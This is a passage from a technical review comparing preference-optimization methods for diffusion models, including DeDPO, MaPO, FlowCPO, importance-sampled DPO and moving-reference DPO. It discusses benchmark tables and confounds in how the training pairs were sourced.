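The last two rows compare labels whose errors follow a pattern with labels whose errors are random, at about the same accuracy. Random flips did more harm, and DeDPO with flipped labels scored 21.72, below DPO trained on only the clean 1,250. Pham and colleagues argue that their correction suits Qwen's errors because they follow a pattern. For example, Qwen tends to choose images that follow the style requested in the prompt, while people often prefer the more photorealistic image even if it ignores part of the request.

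But the advantage of Qwen's labels over random flips was just as large for plain DPO (0.22), which doesn't correct label errors, as for DeDPO (0.19). A simpler explanation is that Qwen makes more of its errors on close pairs, where human labels are also uncertain, while random flips affect clear and close pairs alike. Some of Qwen's "errors" may also be reasonable differences in taste. Experiments with injected noise may therefore be misleading, because the same error rate can do different amounts of damage depending on which pairs are mislabeled.

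A theorem in the paper bounds the tuned model's error by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of pairs grows. The second grows with the fourth power of the labeller's error, so halving that error divides the term by sixteen. The bound is more useful for a labeller that improves as the data grow, and gives little assurance for a fixed labeller that is wrong on one pair in five.

More machine labels hardly helped. Pham and colleagues kept the number of human labels at about 1,250 and increased the machine-labelled pairs from about 3,800 to 98,800, which reduced the human share from 25% to just over 1%. DeDPO's PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 21.91 to 21.96, then fell to 21.89. Plain DPO peaked at 21.82 with 8,800 machine labels and ended at 21.69. At the largest size, the factor $n/n_h$ is about 80, so a single disagreement between a person and the machine has a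 very large effect on an update. This may cancel the benefit of the additional pairs.

Pham and colleagues also varied the total number of pairs from 5,000 to 100,000, with humans labelling 25% of them each time. Plain DPO's score rose from 21.71 to 21.79 at 20,000 pairs, then fell to 21.70 at 100,000. DeDPO's score stayed between 21.85 and 21.91, and was no better with 25,000 human labels than with 1,250. The plain DPO results support Yang and colleagues' finding that adding pairs can stop helping, although the best dataset size was larger than in their experiment and the decline was small. The two experiments are not exactly comparable, because most of the labels in this one came from Qwen.

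Automatic judges gave less consistent results. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred DeDPO's SDXL images to those of DPO trained on 5,000 human labels in about 57% of comparisons and preferred the DPO images in about 30%, although the two models had nearly identical PickScore and HPSv2 values. Gemini may share some preferences with Qwen, the vision-language model whose labels DeDPO used, which could partly explain this result. Shared preferences cannot be the only reason, because Gemini also strongly preferred DeDPO to plain DPO trained with the same Qwen labels.

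### Training without preference labels

A preference label ranks two images but does not indicate whether either is good. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses professional photographs as the preferred samples. An inpainting model makes each dispreferred sample by redrawing the most prominent region of a photograph, which usually introduces defects.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to reduce its denoising error on photographs relative to its error on images it has just generated. A comparison stops contributing to the loss once the photograph's margin reaches 0.001, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The second stage is ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the photographs and their damaged copies.

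The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts. UnifiedReward is another model of human preference, and DeQA estimates technical image quality.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 2.92 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 labelled pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 3.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 | 5.59 |
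| Photographs, no curation | 20.88 | 0.22 | 2.99 | 6.91 | 3.94 | 5.59 |
| Photographs, 512 selected pairs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 3.06 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |

Without curation, the photographs matched or beat Diffusion-DPO on HPSv3, DeQA and the aesthetic score. They produced only 61% of its gain in PickScore, 64% in UnifiedReward and 35% in ImageReward, which are three of the four scores that estimate human preference. The fourth, HPSv3, is a doubtful measure here because the photographs come from the dataset released with it.

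Training on the 512 selected pairs matched or beat Diffusion-DPO on every score. To choose the pairs, Chen and colleagues first removed dull images and pairs with too little visible damage, then kept the photographs with the highest PickScore. Because PickScore was trained on human labels, this version uses preference labels indirectly. Going from 256 to 512 pairs improved results, but larger sets added little more.

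On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on the selected photographs scored higher than Chen and colleagues' own run of Diffusion-DPO on five of the six scores. In a study with 18 participants, it also won on 9 of 15 anime prompts and 10 of 15 concept-art prompts. The benefit may therefore extend beyond photorealism, but these numbers are too small to establish much more.

Other tests suggest that the photographs were not the main reason for the improvement. The DPO stage alone raised PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by only 0.09, while the first stage alone raised it by 0.22. When Chen and colleagues applied the same recipe to generated images from Pick-a-Pic v2, PickScore reached 21.26 and ImageReward 0.67, both well above the results with photographs, though DeQA was lower. Popular generated images from the website Civitai raised PickScore to 21.57 and ImageReward to 0.74, and beat the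 photographs on every metric. The comparison with Diffusion-DPO therefore involves a different training method as well as a different source of supervision.

If 512 automatically constructed pairs can match 851,000 human choices on the usual scores, either most of those choices give the same general information about what makes images attractive, or Diffusion-DPO extracts little of the information they contain. FiFA's success with 5,000 pairs supports the first explanation, since it kept the DPO loss and changed mainly the data. The Pick-a-Pic version of Chen and colleagues' recipe supports the second, since a different training method got more from images in the same dataset.

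Neither result shows that a few hundred or a few thousand human choices would have been enough from the start. FiFA and the selected photographs both depend on PickScore, which was trained on a large number of Pick-a-Pic choices. The photographs used without further curation do not depend on it, but people had already chosen them for their quality before training. The scores also measure average taste, so they cannot show how much the original labels reveal about differences between users.

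## What happens when the pairs come from another model?

Even a correctly labeled pair can teach a model very little if the model would never have produced either image. Many public preference pairs have this problem for the models researchers now tune, because the images came from older generators. In-domain pairs, whose images come from the model being tuned, avoid this problem but require generating and labeling new images for every model.

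The DPO loss has no term for where a pair came from. With unlimited pairs covering every kind of output, and a network flexible enough to fit them all, training would reach the same solution whichever model made the images. Real datasets are finite, so where the images come from determines which comparisons the model can learn from.

Papers differ on which model the pairs should come from. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) write in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference* that DPO assumes pairs drawn from the ideal tuned model $p^*$. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) say in *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* that the pairs should match what the model currently generates. Rafailov and colleagues sampled theirs from the reference model. The derivation of the loss requires none of these sources, but each is a reasonable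 choice for getting the most out of a limited number of pairs.

### What a distant pair can teach

Suppose that for some prompt the reference model produces photographs 99.98% of the time, and oil paintings and watercolours 0.01% of the time each. A pair shows an oil painting and a watercolour, and two thirds of people choose the oil painting. At $\beta = 1$, the ideal tuned model doubles the odds of oil against watercolour. It can do this by producing oil paintings 0.0133% of the time and watercolours 0.0067%. The model has then learned everything in the comparison, but it still produces the same photographs 99.98% of the time.

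In practice, training on the paintings also changes the photographs, because the same parameters produce both. If people chose the oil painting for its composition, the photographs may become better composed, but they may also start to look like oil paintings, and the loss doesn't control which happens.

The signal can also be misleading when the two images come from different generators. Suppose most preferred images come from a newer model with strong contrast and most dispreferred ones from an older model with muted colours. The tuned model can then widen the margin by getting better at denoising high-contrast images and worse at denoising muted ones, without learning much about which of its own images people would like.

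The mismatch should matter most at low noise levels, where the noisy image still shows the texture of the generator that made it. The model then trains on inputs it would rarely receive while sampling. At high noise levels, images from different generators look much more alike, so what the model learns about layout should transfer more easily.

### In-domain and out-of-domain pairs on the same model

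Han and colleagues, who developed FlowCPO, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on both in-domain and out-of-domain pairs. Each in-domain pair was again the best and worst of 16 images from the untuned model for the same prompt, as ranked by an automatic score. The out-of-domain pairs came from Open Image Preferences v1, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs labeled by community volunteers. Its images come from other open models, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

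The table gives averages over five runs at a guidance scale of 3.0, except for the untuned model, which was evaluated once. RFT is SFT on the preferred images. Text rendering measures whether software can read the requested words in the image. PickScore is multiplied by 100.

| Training | Pairs | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.59 | 0.47 | 22.28 | 0.71 |
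| RFT | In-domain | 0.74 | 0.70 | 22.60 | 1.06 |
| FlowDPO | In-domain | 0.81 | 0.74 | 22.76 | 1.04 |
| FlowCPO | In-domain | 0.84 | 0.87 | 22.94 | 1.25 |
| RFT | Out-of-domain | 0.67 | 0.53 | 22.64 | 1.05 |
| FlowDPO | Out-of-domain | 0.61 | 0.48 | 22.54 | 0.91 |
| FlowCPO | Out-of-domain | 0.69 | 0.49 | 22.32 | 1.00 |

FlowDPO gained 0.22 on GenEval and 0.27 on text rendering with in-domain pairs, but only 0.02 and 0.01 with out-of-domain pairs. With out-of-domain pairs, its GenEval score had a standard deviation of 0.014 across runs, so the gain of 0.02 could be noise. FlowDPO beat RFT on both skills with in-domain pairs but lost to it on all four scores with out-of-domain pairs.

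FlowCPO, which uses the mirrored loss on dispreferred images, had the highest out-of-domain GenEval score and the lowest PickScore. Han and colleagues conclude that using both images in a pair does not guarantee an improvement over RFT when other models generated the data.

The comparison has a serious confound, because the in-domain rows combine results from three separately trained models, while each out-of-domain row comes from a single model trained on general human choices and selected by PickScore. For the GenEval column, Han and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 GenEval-type prompts, chose the pairs by GenEval score, and picked the checkpoint with the best GenEval score on validation prompts. They did the same for text rendering, with 19,653 prompts. The model for the last two columns was trained for general preference on 25,432 prompts, using an equal mix of PickScore, HPSv2.1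 and a CLIP score for how well the image fits the prompt.

Han and colleagues also tested every specialist on the other tasks, which helps to show how much the confound matters. These are the results for FlowDPO:

| Training pairs | GenEval | Text rendering | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| In-domain, chosen by GenEval | 0.81 | 0.45 | 1.08 |
| In-domain, chosen by text rendering | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
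| In-domain, general preference | 0.39 | 0.55 | 1.04 |
| Out-of-domain, general preference | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Training for GenEval did not improve text rendering, or vice versa. The fairest comparison is between the two general-preference sets, since neither targets a particular skill. The model trained on the in-domain set scored 0.07 higher on text rendering and 0.13 higher on ImageReward than the model trained on the other set, but 0.22 lower on GenEval, where it also fell well below the untuned model.

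Most of the difference between 0.81 and 0.61 on GenEval therefore seems to come from choosing pairs for that test, not from which model made the images. The remaining advantage of in-domain pairs is smaller and doesn't extend to every score. Even the two general-preference sets differ in their prompts, size and labellers.

For RFT, the two general-preference sets gave similar results. In-domain and out-of-domain training reached 0.69 and 0.67 on GenEval, 0.57 and 0.53 on text rendering, and 1.06 and 1.05 on ImageReward. This is plausible because RFT only needs good images, while FlowDPO also needs the difference between two images to be informative for the model.

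### Why SFT helps one model and harms another

RFT improves out of domain because the preferred images came from better models than the one being trained, and a weaker model can improve by imitating a stronger one. At their own settings, FLUX.1-dev scores 0.66 on GenEval and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scores 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the untuned Medium model.

By the same reasoning, SFT should harm a model that is already better than its training images. Fu and colleagues report this kind of reversal on Pick-a-Pic v2, with scores measured on the HPSv2 test prompts.

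| Model | Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | None | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | 5.49 | −0.05 |
| SD 1.5 | SFT | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 5.79 | 0.66 |
| SD 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 5.66 | 0.17 |
| SDXL | None | 0.2290 | 0.2900 | 6.13 | 0.90 |
| SDXL | SFT | 0.2228 | 0.2883 | 5.97 | 0.85 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2288 | 0.2927 | 6.14 | 1.02 |

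On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SFT beat Diffusion-DPO on every score. On SDXL, SFT fell below the untuned model on every score, while Diffusion-DPO left PickScore almost unchanged and raised ImageReward.

If the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic are better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's output and worse than SDXL's, SFT should pull both models toward the same quality and shrink the gap between them. The table supports this. SFT cut SDXL's lead from 0.0202 to 0.0060 on PickScore and from 0.95 to 0.19 on ImageReward, while Diffusion-DPO left most of the gap in place (0.0157 and 0.85). *Linear-DPO* also reports that SFT reduced SDXL's lead on PickScore, from 0.0154 to 0.0034.

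Other results suggest that data quality is only part of the explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Adaptive-DPO, SFT on the same dataset slightly improved SDXL on both ImageReward and PickScore, though Diffusion-DPO still did better. The learning rate and the length of training determine how far SFT moves a model toward its data, so a lower learning rate or shorter training might improve some qualities before damaging others.

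Hong and colleagues also found that SFT harmed SDXL, lowering PickScore from 22.4 to 22.0 and the aesthetic score from 6.03 to 5.95. This may not independently confirm Fu and colleagues' result, because both groups used published models where they could and may have tested the same SFT model. A more direct test would compare the scores of the preferred training images with those of each model's images for the same prompts.

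### How the reference can block a new style

SFT moves a model toward its training images whether or not the reference model would have produced them. DPO's ideal solution instead multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a style that the reference model very rarely produces needs a very large reward to become common.

Suppose the reference model draws a cartoon once in 10,000 images, and people choose the cartoon over a photograph 95% of the time. The cartoon's reward is then about 3 higher than the photograph's. At $\beta = 1$, the cartoon's odds increase by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and cartoons become 0.2% of the output. For half of the images to be cartoons, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.33.

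The same obstacle appears when training on a single pair. Suppose the reference model gives a preferred cartoon a log-likelihood of −400 and a dispreferred photograph −100. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the cartoon to −360 and lowers the photograph to −110. The margin relative to the reference is now 50, which $\beta$ scales to 5, so the logistic factor in the gradient has fallen below 0.01 and the pair has almost no further effect. The model still gives the photograph a log-likelihood 250 higher than the cartoon's, but the DPO loss on this pair is near zero because it measures only how far the model has moved from the reference.

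A smaller $\beta$ would keep the pair active for longer. At $\beta = 0.01$, the logistic factor at the same margin would still be 0.38. Hong and colleagues argue against this remedy, citing work on language models in which a smaller $\beta$ reduced output quality. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference on every pair, including those where it should stay close.

### MaPO: training without a reference model

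Hong and colleagues call this problem reference mismatch and define it as the divergence between the distribution of the preference data and the initial reference model. They cannot compute this divergence for images, so they estimate it with DINOv2, a network that turns images into vectors. They compare the vectors of the dataset's images with those of images that the reference model generates for the same prompts, and take lower similarity as a sign of greater mismatch. This measure is rough, because two images that the same model generates for one prompt can also differ greatly.

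Their method, margin-aware preference optimization (MaPO), compares the tuned model's denoising errors directly. With $e^w$ and $e^l$ for the errors on the preferred and dispreferred images, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPO}} = e^w - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\varphi(e^w) - \varphi(e^l)\big), \qquad \varphi(e) = \left(\frac{e}{\exp(e)-1}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The first term is ordinary SFT. The function $\varphi$ turns an error into a score that is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls toward 0 as the error grows. In this loss, $\beta$ controls how quickly the score falls and is unrelated to a KL penalty.

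Because $\varphi$ stays between 0 and 1, the loss pushes the dispreferred image away only weakly. Differentiating the loss shows that the weight on this push never exceeds 0.37, while the weight on the preferred image is at least 1. The push is often much weaker. If both errors are 0.01, its weight is about 0.13 at $\beta = 128$ and about 0.0015 at $\beta = 1{,}024$. Hong and colleagues use a larger $\beta$ when the mismatch is large, which brings MaPO even closer to SFT.

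Besides dropping Diffusion-DPO's reference model, MaPO adds an SFT term and reduces the weight on dispreferred images. Han and colleagues' experiments with the signed loss suggest that a reduced weight can help a great deal by itself.

### Five tasks with increasing mismatch

Hong and colleagues tested MaPO on SDXL in five tasks, listed here from the smallest mismatch to the largest:

- General preference, using Pick-a-Pic v2.
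- Cultural representation, where the model learns to depict people with East Asian features.
- Safe generation, where the dispreferred images include unsafe ones.
- Style learning, where the model learns to draw cartoons.
- Personalization, where the model learns to depict one particular object or animal, such as someone's dog, from a few photographs.

Pick-a-Pic had the smallest mismatch, although other models made many of its images. On its test prompts, MaPO and Diffusion-DPO both scored 22.9 on PickScore, and they scored 31.2 and 31.1 on HPSv2.1. MaPO was clearly better on the aesthetic score, with 6.34 compared with 6.03 for both Diffusion-DPO and the untuned model.

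For the three middle tasks, the MaPO paper uses 20,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and new images generated with FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of FLUX. Two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o, served as judges. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO was small for cultural representation, larger for safe generation and largest for style learning. After training on 5,000 cartoon pairs, the MaPO model drew landscapes as cartoons, while the Diffusion-DPO model barely learned the style.

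We would expect this pattern if the reference model blocks adaptation, but the evidence comes from only three tasks. These tasks differ in more than mismatch, and one point on a judge's ten-point scale may not mean the same for safety as for style. The same kind of judge also selected the training data, keeping only examples that scored above 5.

SFT is a useful control because it has no reference model either. It failed to improve cultural representation, and on safe generation it got worse as the training set grew. Removing the reference model was therefore not enough, and the dispreferred images must have contributed something despite their low weight. Hong and colleagues explain that the model learns from the safety data mainly through the unsafe dispreferred images, which SFT never uses. The two failures also show that SFT can do badly with images from a newer generator than the model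 being trained.

Personalization has the largest mismatch, because the preferred images are photographs of the object and the model generates the dispreferred ones. It should therefore be the strongest test, but Hong and colleagues do not compare MaPO with Diffusion-DPO on this task. They compare it with two specialised methods: DreamBooth, which relies mainly on SFT, and direct consistency optimization (DCO), which uses a reference model.

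| Method | Aesthetic score | Match to prompt | Similarity to the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 5.91 | 61.60 | 84.69 |
| DCO | 5.92 | 70.45 | 89.12 |
| MaPO | 5.97 | 73.60 | 89.51 |

MaPO had the best scores, but DCO, which uses a reference model, came within 0.4 points of it on similarity. This suggests that a reference model doesn't always prevent a model from learning something new. Hong and colleagues conclude only that a reference may not be necessary even when the mismatch is large. How a loss uses a reference probably matters more than whether it uses one.

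### What removing the reference costs

Removing the reference saves computation, since each pair needs two network predictions instead of four. Hong and colleagues measured 14.5% less training time and 17.5% less peak memory, not counting the memory for the model itself. MaPO could also fit 16 pairs on each GPU, compared with 4 for Diffusion-DPO.

Without a reference model, the loss doesn't adjust for how easy each image is to denoise. A photograph of a blank wall might have an error of 0.02 and one of a busy street 0.10, because the wall contains less detail. Diffusion-DPO subtracts the reference model's errors, so both images start with the same implicit reward. Under MaPO at $\beta = 128$, the wall starts with a score of 0.28 and the street with a score close to 0, whichever one people preferred. Fu and colleagues similarly object that removing the reference weakens the calibration of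 absolute errors.

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, neither MaPO nor Diffusion-DPO was clearly better. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, MaPO had a higher ImageReward than Diffusion-DPO (0.33 against 0.17) but a slightly lower PickScore (0.2124 against 0.2131). On SDXL, MaPO had a lower ImageReward (0.97 against 1.02) but a slightly higher PickScore (0.2293 against 0.2288). MaPO was also far behind SFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is surprising because their gradients are so similar. The learning rate or the length of training may have differed, since Fu and colleagues implemented MaPO themselves for that model and used published versions of other methods where available.

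### Real videos and damaged copies

Cheng and colleagues accept the mismatch and try to make the pairs informative anyway. They work on video, where in-domain pairs take especially long to generate. CogVideoX, an open video diffusion model, can take 550 seconds to generate one high-definition clip on an Nvidia H100 GPU.

The preferred samples are real clips, and the dispreferred samples are edited copies of them. Some edits disturb the motion by playing the clip backwards or shuffling blocks of up to a fifth of its frames. Others blur the frames, shift their colours or add noise, and a third group combines both kinds of damage. No person or reward model has to compare the clips, and the supply of pairs is practically unlimited.

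Both clips in a pair show the same scene, so the general difference between real footage and generated video affects both errors and should largely cancel in the margin, leaving the effect of the damage. But the damage may not resemble the model's own mistakes. A model that never generates people walking backwards gains little from learning to avoid it, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits imitate real artefacts imperfectly.

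They trained the 2-billion-parameter version of CogVideoX with a DPO loss plus an SFT term on the real clips. The DPO loss they print is the signed loss, but they also describe a reference model and set $\beta$ to 5,000, so the training code probably used the full Diffusion-DPO loss. Thirty participants rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to prompt |
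|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.12 | 2.32 | 3.92 |
| SFT on real clips | 2.98 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Real and edited clips | 3.51 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

The edited clips improved motion by 1.01 points over SFT and visual quality by 0.53. SFT alone lowered visual quality, even though real footage presumably looks better than the output of a small video model. Good training images or clips are therefore not always enough for SFT to succeed. Cheng and colleagues write that SFT fixed problems with image quality but produced nearly static clips, whereas the participants rated the SFT model's images lower and its motion higher than the untuned model's.

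Cheng and colleagues also claim to prove that DPO works when real and generated videos have different distributions. They show that a better model earns a higher expected reward, rewrite the Bradley–Terry model in terms of individual frames, and derive the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective. None of these results treats the origin of the training pairs as a condition or a source of error. The results confirm that the ideal solution does not depend on that origin, but they do not show how close training on a finite set of real clips will come to it. The proofs also treat a video as frames generated one after another, while CogVideoX denoises all the frames together.

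The experiments also do not show whether easily made edited pairs can replace in-domain ones, because Cheng and colleagues do not compare their method with DPO on clips that CogVideoX generated itself. They compare it with the untuned model, with SFT and, through example clips, with two other open video generators, Open-Sora and OpenSoraPlan.

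## What happens as the tuned model moves away from its reference?

Preference pairs that match a model's output perfectly at the start can stop matching it later, because training changes what the model generates while the pairs stay the same. This drift starts at zero and grows as the model learns, whereas pairs made from another model's images are mismatched before the first update.

Suppose a model produces vivid images 20% of the time and muted ones 80%, and people prefer the vivid ones. If the preference dataset consists of random pairs of images from this model, only 4% of the pairs compare two vivid images. Training then raises the share of vivid images to 90%. In new pairs drawn from the tuned model, 81% would compare two vivid images, but the dataset still has only 4%, so it contains little information about which vivid images people like best.

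### A ratio for every noise level

Importance sampling is the standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution. It estimates an average under a distribution $p$ from samples of another distribution $q$ by weighting each sample by $p/q$. If the model is now three times as likely to produce an image as the source of the data was, that image gets a weight of three.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, bring this idea to preference training with a method called importance-sampled DPO. The ratio for a finished image would need the intractable likelihood, so they compute one for a single denoising step:

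$$\log w(t) = \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) - \log q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, x_0).$$

The ratio $w(t)$ is the tuned model's density for the step divided by the forward process's density for the same step, given the clean image $x_0$. The paper also defines a version with the density under an earlier copy of the model in the denominator.

During Diffusion-DPO training, the model's step densities for preferred and dispreferred samples changed differently across noise levels, which are numbered from 0 to 1,000. At levels 0 to 100, the densities fluctuated and often fell for both samples. At levels 500 to 600, they separated clearly, and the preferred sample's density was higher. At levels 900 to 1,000, both densities rose but stayed close together. The ratio was low near level 0 and reached about 1 between levels 500 and 600.

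The unreliable noise levels near 0 are the ones that determine fine texture, because images at those levels are almost clean under the usual numbering. Yang and colleagues describe these levels as close to pure noise, but their formulas follow the usual numbering.

The low ratios there are what the formula predicts. Both densities are Gaussian, and if they have the same variance, the logarithm of the ratio averages to a negative multiple of the denoising error:

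$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log w(t)] = -k_t\,\mathbb{E}_q\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2.$$

Near $t=0$ the Gaussians are narrow, so $k_t$ is large. The error is also large, because noise is hard to detect in an almost clean image.

### How far can the ratios be trusted?

A low ratio does not by itself indicate drift. The forward density depends on the clean image, which the model has to estimate, so even the best possible model makes errors that lower the typical ratio.

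Comparisons at the same noise level are more informative. In one test, the preferred videos came from HunyuanVideo, a stronger generator, and the dispreferred ones from CogVideoX-2B, the model in training. These pairs had lower ratios than CogVideoX-2B's own videos. The mismatch was there from the start and didn't come from drift, but the result suggests that the ratio can detect unfamiliar data.

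With an earlier copy of the model in the denominator, the ratio would measure drift more directly, since it would be 1 until training changed the model. But the ratio's logarithm would average to a weighted difference between two denoising errors, which the Diffusion-DPO loss already uses in place of the likelihood. Exponentiating the logarithm to get the ratio would magnify any error in that surrogate. An error of 1 in the logarithm multiplies the ratio by 2.7, and an error of 5 multiplies it by 148.

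A ratio for one step can also be close to 1 when the whole path has become unlikely. Fifty ratios of 0.95 multiply to about 0.08. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are proxies, which may miss changes in the model during training. The ratios can serve as a warning, but they cannot correct the data the way true importance weights would.

### Clipping the ratios

The simpler of their two methods, DPO-C&M (for "clipping and masking"), clips the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ and multiplies each pair's loss by the result. Clipping alone does not mask any noise level, since with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ even one with a ratio of zero keeps 80% of its weight.

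Importance-sampled DPO puts a weight inside the logistic function instead. Yang and colleagues attach the ratio to the reward, so solving for the reward divides by the ratio:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\tilde w\,\beta\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}\Big]\Big)\right].$$

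Here $\tilde w$ is the larger of the two samples' values of $1/w$, after clipping. Both samples need the same weight so that the $Z(c)$ terms cancel. The formula in the appendix divides by $\tilde w$, which reverses the weight's effect, but the derivation supports multiplying.

Ordinary importance sampling would reduce the influence of an unlikely sample, but the inverse weight does so only for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a clear margin. With $\tilde w = 1.2$, the weight makes the gradient 20% larger at a margin of zero and about a third smaller at a scaled margin of 3.

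The table gives total scores on VBench, which combines 16 measures of video quality and fit to the prompt. Wan2.1-1.3B is a flow-matching model.

| Model | Untuned | Diffusion-DPO | DPO-C&M | Importance-sampled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B, 500 steps | 80.91 | 81.16 | 81.37 | 81.53 |
| CogVideoX-2B, 1,000 steps | 80.91 | 67.28 | 81.46 | 81.68 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.91 | 82.02 | 82.17 | 82.28 |
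| Wan2.1-1.3B | 84.26 | 84.41 | 84.54 | 84.78 |

The differences are small except at 1,000 steps, where Diffusion-DPO collapsed. CogVideoX-2B had generated the 10,000 training pairs, so an initial mismatch between the model and the data cannot explain the collapse. Drift from the reference could explain it. Overfitting could too, since 1,000 steps amount to about 26 passes over the data if the stated batch size of four applies to each of the 16 GPUs. A third possible cause is repulsion from the dispreferred samples, because the densities of the preferred and dispreferred samples often fell together at low noise levels.

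Yang and colleagues restricted Diffusion-DPO to noise levels 400 to 700, where the ratio was above 0.9. Its scores were higher and more stable, but the model still collapsed eventually. The unreliable levels therefore contributed to the failure but were not its only cause.

The methods also differed in $\beta$, which was 2 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.02 for the two new methods. This difference probably did not create the new methods' advantage, because Diffusion-DPO performed worse than the untuned model at very small values of $\beta$.

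Annotators ranked videos from four versions of CogVideoX-2B for 200 prompts. Importance-sampled DPO came first in 67% of cases, DPO-C&M in 29%, and Diffusion-DPO and the untuned model together in the remaining 4%.

Importance-sampled DPO can be tested on language models, whose likelihoods can be computed exactly. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to user instructions, it raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 43.5%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. SimPO, which uses neither importance ratios nor a reference model, reached 44.7%. The ratios may help, but a simpler change to the loss did at least as well here.

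### Letting the reference follow

Kang and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) change the reference model instead of reweighting the pairs. Every 32, 64 or 128 steps, they replace the reference with a copy of the tuned model. This resets every margin to zero, so pairs that had stopped contributing regain their starting weight.

The cost is a weaker tie to the original model. If training reached its ideal solution between updates, each update would multiply the probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$. After $k$ rounds the model would be

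$$p_k(x\mid c) \propto p_{\text{init}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\big(k\,r(c,x)/\beta\big),$$

where $p_{\text{init}}$ is the original model. This is the solution of a single round with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$. If one round doubles an image's odds against another, five rounds multiply them by 32. A fixed reference limits how far the model can improve, while a reference that keeps moving eventually imposes no limit at all. Linear-DPO's moving average has the same weakness, and MaPO drops the reference altogether.

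When Kang and colleagues updated the reference every 32 steps without a limit, the model lost its ability to produce plausible images. To prevent this, they compare the average denoising loss of the current reference with that of the original model on a few preferred images from the batch, and freeze the reference once the absolute difference exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The tuned model can keep changing after that, but the reference stays near the original. They set $\delta$ to 0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.003 for SDXL.

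This check measures a change in loss, not distance from the original model. If the error rises by 0.01 on half the monitored images and falls by 0.01 on the other half, the estimate is zero even though the model has changed.

They also adjust the treatment of noise levels, because differences in denoising error are much smaller at noisy levels than at cleaner ones. Training draws noisy levels more often and multiplies the margin by

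$$\lambda(t) = 1 + \alpha\cdot\text{norm}\big(1/\sqrt{\text{SNR}(t)}\big),$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, "norm" rescales the values across noise levels, and $\alpha$ is 1 or 2. The factor is largest for the noisiest images. Since it also multiplies $\beta$, it strengthens the tie to the reference at those levels.

The table gives win rates against the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, averaged over five automatic scores.

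| Training | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 69.4 |
| More draws at noisy levels | 67.8 |
| Moving reference | 76.8 |
| Moving reference, more noisy draws | 77.0 |
| Moving reference, more noisy draws, scaled margin | 78.8 |
| Reference reset to the original at the threshold | 69.6 |
| $\beta$ lowered from 5,000 to 1,000 | 69.5 |
| Learning rate five times higher | 24.4 |

The moving reference accounts for most of the gain. Sampling noisy levels more often hurt results when used alone and made almost no difference when combined with the moving reference. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that the noisiest levels carry little signal. Scaling the margin added another 1.9 points.

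Lowering $\beta$ hardly helped, although in the ideal case it has the same effect as moving the reference. This is likely because 1,000 steps do not come close to the ideal solution, so the result depends on the path training takes. Moving the reference repeatedly restores the weight of every pair, while lowering $\beta$ only makes the weights fade more slowly.

The average win rate was 78.8% at a threshold of $\delta = 0.005$, but lower at 0.001 (74.8%) and at 0.025 (71.5%). Kang and colleagues compared these thresholds on the same prompts they used for the main results, but the gain was just as clear on PartiPrompts, where the average rose from 64.9% to 78.2%.

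On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SFT reached 76.8% on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, the same as Diffusion-DPO with only the moving reference added. Much of the benefit on this model may therefore come from letting it move further toward better images. SDXL is a harder test because SFT on Pick-a-Pic often makes that model worse. On SDXL, the full method averaged 69.3%, compared with 65.1% for the released Diffusion-DPO model.

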